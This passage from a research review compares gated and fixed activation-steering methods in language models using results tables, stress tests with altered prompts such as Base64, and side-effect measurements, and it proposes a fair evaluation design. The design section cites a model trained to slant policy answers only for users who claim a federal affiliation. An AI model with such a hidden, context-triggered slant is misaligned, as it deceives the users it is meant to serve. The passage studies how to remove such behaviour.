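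| Method | Concept expression gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Benefit kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| PSR, one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 82% |
| RePS (fixed) | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| SSV (fixed) | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 57% |
| Difference of means (fixed) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

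At a single layer, the gated method, PSR, did worse than RePS on all three English measures. It did much better when applied at every layer, so the number of layers may matter more than the gate. To check this, Yang and colleagues would have needed to test a fixed vector with its own strength at each layer. In other languages, both versions of PSR kept more of their benefit than the fixed vectors did. This is some evidence that the gate helps, although PSR's training objective also differs.

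Gates had little chance to help in this evaluation because the model had to express the concept on every prompt, and the instructions asked for it even where it seemed out of place. No method had examples of contexts where it should leave the behaviour unchanged.

Yang and colleagues scored several ability tests from the probabilities of the possible answers, which may also have helped prompting. A model can easily ignore an irrelevant instruction when it only has to choose a letter, but a steering vector still changes the model's activations unless its gate closes.

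Yang and colleagues did not test CAST, CLAS or SADI. MetaSteer and jointly trained CLAS gates have outscored prompting, but only in their developers' own tests.

### Stress tests of fixed vectors

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering still works when the prompt changes. Its three "gates" are pass marks for control, general ability and robustness. None of the four steering methods it tests is gated.

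They chose one steering strength per method on clean prompts and kept it when they changed the prompts. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, CAA raised the average probability of the wanted answer to questions about hallucination from 0.59 to 0.78. Adding a role to the prompt lowered it to 0.67. Encoding the prompt in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols, lowered it to 0.49, about the same as guessing between two answers.

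The Base64 result may show only that this old model can't read Base64. Ding and colleagues measured robustness by dividing the steered model's score on altered prompts by its score on clean ones, without checking how the unsteered model did on the altered prompts. Their measure also makes weak vectors look robust. In Qwen2.5-7B, CAA raised the probability only from 0.46 to 0.52. With Base64 the probability was 0.51, so CAA appeared to keep 98% of its performance.

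Even so, researchers should run tests like these on gated methods. A gate adds another point of failure, because a change in wording could stop it from detecting the context even if the behaviour vector still works.

### Side effects that a gate cannot remove

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected all 67 behaviours on their list. They used ungated difference-of-means vectors in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each vector, they generated replies at five strengths, had another model score every behaviour from 1 to 4, and fitted a line to the scores.

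Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, depending on the model. The median significant effect was a change of 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which replies became more elaborate or more terse.

Side effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity can't predict this asymmetry because it is the same whichever vector comes first.

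These results suggest that a gate can prevent side effects only in contexts where it stays closed. If steering towards concision also makes a reply less helpful, a gate that opens when concision is wanted will let both changes through, and removing the second change requires a better vector.

Ong and colleagues averaged over six kinds of prompt, from coding to emotional support, so their published matrix doesn't separate the two cases. A side effect that is positive in one context and negative in another could cancel out in the average. Breaking the matrix down by context would show where a gate could help before anyone builds one.

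### The comparisons side by side

| Evaluation | Gated or adaptive method | Baseline | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | CAST-style gate | Same methods, no gate or filter | Effectiveness and side effects on 18 datasets | Similar or better effectiveness and smaller side effects, except for bias |
| Siu and colleagues | CAST-style gate | Same methods with a filter | Same | More effective for refusal and usually for hallucination, with similar or slightly larger side effects; worse for bias |
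| Luo and colleagues | CAST | CAA | Four behaviours and four ability tests | About 40% of the effect and 53% of the cost |
| Luo and colleagues | SADI | CAA | Same | At least 95% of the effect and 36% of the cost |
| Yang and colleagues | PSR at all layers | Prompting | Concept expression and eleven side effects | Stronger expression, larger side effects |
| Yang and colleagues | PSR at one layer | RePS | Expression, relevance and fluency | Worse on all three in English |
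| Ding and colleagues | None | Unsteered model and clean prompts | Control, ability and robustness | Fixed vectors often fail when prompts change |
| Ong and colleagues | None | Range of steering strengths | Scores for 67 behaviours | Significant side effects in 33–50% of pairs |

### What a fair test needs

None of these evaluations used a behaviour known to appear only in a certain context. A model trained to have such a behaviour would be a better subject, such as the one Haselhorst and colleagues trained to slant its policy answers only for users who claim a federal affiliation. The aim would be to remove the slant without changing any other answers. A fixed vector might do this, so the test has to measure the quality of the other answers as well as the slant.

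At least five alternatives belong beside the learned gate:

| Alternative | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Fixed vector with one strength | Whether the gate improves on the simplest method |
| Fixed vector with its own strength at each layer | Whether the gain comes from tuning the layers |
| Gate that opens at random, as often as the learned one | Whether the gain comes from steering less often |
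| Gate that follows the true context labels | How much the learned gate loses through mistakes |
| Prompt that states the same condition | Whether steering is needed |

Each method should get the same labelled examples and a similar amount of tuning. Siu and colleagues, for instance, tried several strengths at each layer for methods that add a vector, but chose only the layer for methods that remove a direction. For prompting, equal tuning means trying many wordings and choosing the best on the same validation examples. The prompt could also include some of the labelled data as worked examples.

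The prompt has to include the condition, because an instruction to be balanced with everyone corresponds to a fixed vector. A suitable prompt might be "If the user claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position, give a balanced answer. Otherwise, answer as usual." Prompting could also backfire, as the instruction against unexpected characters did in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

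Researchers should compare the methods at strengths that degrade the other answers equally. Otherwise, a gate can look good merely because the fixed vector was too strong, as CAA was in the test by Luo and colleagues.

The test prompts should also include contexts not used to set the gate. These should vary in subject, format and language, and include near misses, such as a federal employee asking for a recipe or a teacher asking about policy. A gate tuned on policy questions and Alpaca instructions might separate those two sets perfectly by detecting politics, and would then also open for the teacher's question.

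Each of these contexts needs enough prompts of its own. If the model slants half of its answers in a context, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 prompts and about 3 with 1,000.
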